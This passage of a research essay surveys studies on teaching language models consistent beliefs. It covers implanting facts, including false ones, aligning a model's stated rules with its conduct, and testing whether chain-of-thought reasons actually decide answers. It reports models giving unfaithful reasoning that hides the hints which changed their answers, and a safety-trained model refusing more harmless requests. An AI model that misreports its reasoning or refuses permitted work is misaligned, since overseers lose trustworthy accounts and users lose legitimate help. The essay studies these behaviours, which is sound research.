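If the model doesn't draw the conclusions during training, a developer can generate them beforehand and train on those too. Akyürek and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B. The model writes statements that follow from or contradict a seed statement. An algorithm then finds the most probable way to mark all the statements true or false without contradiction, and the model trains on the ones marked true. When the goal is to teach the model a new fact, the algorithm treats the seed as true and discards statements that conflict with it.

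Trained with this method on ten new facts, the model answered 42% of questions about their consequences correctly, compared with under 1% after training on the facts alone. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 15% and 4%. The method also helped when questions reworded the facts. After training on the names of celebrities' parents, the model could name the child of a given parent 48% of the time, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also judged pairs of contradictory statements, such as "Zendaya grew up in the US" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland". It called both true in 34% of pairs before training and in 19% after training that used no outside information.

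Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a more controlled comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Much of their data used nonsense words, so that pretraining couldn't help. For example, a model might learn that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then have to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model generally drew such inferences better with the training texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The researchers therefore had a model write out what followed from the texts in its prompt, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning scored near zero, while fine-tuning with the added inferences did almost as well as putting everything in the prompt. The model still had difficulty with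 categories about which the training data gave only one fact.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) compared several kinds of added training text. They wrote 75 short news items and 375 questions about what followed from them. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a related question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is. Qwen2.5 models generated paraphrases of the news, implications of it, or questions and answers about it, and were then trained on that text. In the 14B model, paraphrases helped little, implications helped more, and questions and answers helped most. In the larger models, training on questions and answers worked nearly as well as putting the news in the prompt, but only for mathematics and coding. The gains were smaller for discoveries and world events, which are more like the subjects of contested claims.

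Park and colleagues also stated the news at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer. The models then learned almost nothing. They attribute this to the news making the answer easy to predict, which leaves little to learn from it. This experiment supports the first section's calculation, in which good reasons weakened the training signal on "yes".

This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that having both facts in one document helps. But knowing whom Russ married doesn't help a model predict where Hay was born, so it still has to learn the second fact, whereas good reasons do help it predict their conclusion. A developer who wants the model to learn both the reasons and the conclusion could add training items that state the conclusion, and what follows from it, without giving the reasons first.

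Shi found that practice questions written for each new fact helped only when the answer was already in the training text. On the 213 questions whose answers weren't in the text, models trained with the practice questions scored between 27% and 34%, about the same as with plain fine-tuning. A model trained on added inferences may therefore learn only those inferences. Someone also has to decide which inferences to add, and people who disagree about the minimum wage often disagree about what follows from a position on it. For example, whether an opponent of minimum wages must also oppose rent caps depends on the principle behind the opposition.

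### How far an implanted fact spreads

The earlier tests of belief depth measured whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks. A narrower test measures whether the model's belief rises in statements that the fact makes more likely and falls in their negations. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes such a test on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The training documents asserted one of three false facts: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. The test used 20 related statements for each fact, such as that schools have updated their science curricula, along with their negations. A truth probe scored each one between 0 and 1.

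The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The last column shows whether the published averages meet this coherence condition.

| Model and fact | Change in the fact | Change in its consequences | Change in their negations | Consequences plus negations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | 0.88 → 1.09 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 1.20 → 1.25 |
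| 3B, mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | 1.23 → 1.11 |
| 8B, cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.97 → 0.88 |
| 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 | 0.98 → 0.88 |

The probe score for the fact always rose, but in the 8B model the scores for its consequences rose in only one of three cases. The effect spread more widely in the 3B model, but it also changed the scores of unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same. In four of the six runs, the sum ended further from 1 than it started. Probe scores aren't true probabilities, so a sum of 0.88 doesn't by itself show a contradiction, but there is no sign that training on the fact made the models more coherent.

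Training also narrowed the gap between the 8B model's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to the false content, since training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged. But training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may be part of the cause.

### Fitting principles to conduct, or conduct to principles

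A model usually states its principles in one conversation and acts on them in another, and ordinary training never compares the two. For example, before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B said it would not produce text that exemplifies stereotypes or discrimination, but it wrote an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to close the gap between the rules they state and how they respond. The model states the rule it follows for a category of requests and, separately, responds to a request from that category. A jury of model judges, each following a different ethical theory, scores how well the response fits the rule. Reinforcement learning then changes the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

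Changing the rules made them far more accurate. To test them, another model read each rule and wrote requests that the trained model should refuse under that rule. The trained model refused 92% of these, up from 36% before training. Changing the responses made the model safer, cutting the success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%. When both were trained at once, the model refused 91% of the requests written from its rules, and 3.5% of attacks succeeded.

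The safer model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is a bigger drawback than the paper's abstract suggests. It's doubtful how much its stated rules contributed, because a comparison model whose judge scored responses without seeing any rule was slightly better at refusing the requests that its own rules required it to refuse.

In another experiment, Pres and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce flips of named coins, each with its own hidden bias. For some coins, the training data included only the flips. The model reproduced these coins' biases but couldn't state them accurately. Its stated biases fitted its own flips worse than using the average for every coin would have (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect fit). Training its statements to match its flips raised the R² to 0.65. On ten coins left out of that training, the R² reached 0.64, about the same as for a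 model that had been given the biases of the other coins.

Conclusion-only training could leave a model applying a principle that it can't state. Training its explanations to fit its conduct might teach it to state that principle. A model that says the state shouldn't set prices but drafts rent caps could be made consistent by changing either its conduct or its principle, and the two changes would lead it to give a council opposite advice. It would stop recommending rent caps if its conduct changed to fit its principle, but would keep recommending them if it learned to say that it opposes price controls except on rent.

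### Whether the stated reasons decide the answer

A model trained on arguments may repeat them even when something else determines its answer. The reasons it gives are faithful only if they produced the answer, so even a sound argument can be unfaithful.

In a common test, the tester asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, its written reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. These figures depend on the grading method, since three ways of classifying the same outputs gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

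Fine-tuning a model on a position resembles giving it a hint in every prompt, except that the influence is in the weights, so the model has no text to cite. Such an influence would probably be harder for the model to report than a hint in its prompt.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning. It found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. For the minimum-wage claim, a tester could ask one copy of a model whether a large rise would reduce employment and another whether employment would stay the same or grow. If both copies answer yes and argue well, their answers were not based on the arguments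 they gave.

A more direct test changes a stated reason and checks whether the answer changes to match. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits that each imply a particular new answer. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changes or gets worse, since a garbled step can also cause either.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with edits of this kind. In its fact-checking task, a model answers a few yes-or-no questions about a claim, then gives a verdict that follows from those answers by a fixed rule. The researchers reversed some of the answers and asked for the verdict again. On average, the original verdict agreed with the model's own answers in 72% of cases, but the original and new verdicts both agreed with their respective sets of answers in only 49%. For the largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters,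 these figures were 45% and 10%.

The models could get 82% of the verdicts right without the intermediate questions, so they had another way to reach an answer. Across the four tasks, Somov and colleagues found that models relied less on the intermediate steps when they could solve the problem directly. This is a bad sign for trained positions, because fine-tuning on "yes" teaches the model to answer directly. The gap largely disappeared when a separate tool computed the verdict from the model's answers. Training models to follow edited steps also helped substantially.

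Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's free-form reasoning and let the model continue. The model passed if the planted argument made some difference and the model either kept its reasoning and answer on the same side or explained the switch. Twelve models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they changed sides without explanation. The test also fails one good response, in which the model spots the flaw, says so and returns to its original view, because the argument then shows no effect.

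Failures were less common in law and paper review, where there is more room for argument, than in mathematics and code, which is mildly encouraging for contested claims. Han and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning tended to preserve faithfulness, while adding reinforcement learning on checkable answers could reduce it even when accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once they controlled for differences between models and tasks.

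None of these studies tested a position that the model had learned through fine-tuning, but the method would transfer easily. Researchers could have a model write its labour-cost argument about an invented county, reverse the claim that the work would cost more than it brings in, and let the model finish from there. Because the edit appears in the model's own reasoning rather than in an opponent's refutation, the model has no user to resist or please. If it still concludes that the county will lose jobs, and gives no other reason, the argument did not decide its answer. Repeating the test on a copy trained on the conclusion alone would show whether training on arguments had made the reasons matter more.

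### Consistent and wrong

A model can be consistently wrong. For example, it could claim that every price control does harm, however the question is worded, accept everything that follows from that claim, and advise accordingly. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method could train a model to produce logically consistent falsehoods, which would make more effective misinformation. Pres and colleagues point out that a model that says it refuses every request, and does, is perfectly consistent. In practice, their models tended to drift towards the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers had to reward engagement with harmless requests and ask for rules that say what the model will and won't do. They also needed requests on both sides of each rule, because a rule about refusals can't be tested on a model that never refuses anything.

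A model's views can be consistent and still be false, but any inconsistency means that at least one of them is wrong. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B, but only 0.4 to C, which follows from A and B together, at least one of those figures has to change. On a contested claim, that may be the only error anyone can prove. Consistency also makes mistakes easier to find. A few counties where employment held up count against a model's whole view of wages only if the model bases its forecasts on that view.

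Deciding which figure to change is harder. Raising C to 0.7 would restore consistency, but so would lowering A to 0.6 or B to 0.5, and logic gives no reason to prefer any of these. Akyürek and colleagues prove that their method improves accuracy under certain conditions, one of which is that the model usually answers the seed questions correctly. That is a reasonable assumption for facts about celebrities, but nobody can check it for the minimum wage. When a developer makes "yes" the seed and marks it as true, the procedure discards any generated statement that contradicts it, however strong the evidence for that statement. The model then becomes more consistent because the developer has decided in advance which of its beliefs it must drop.
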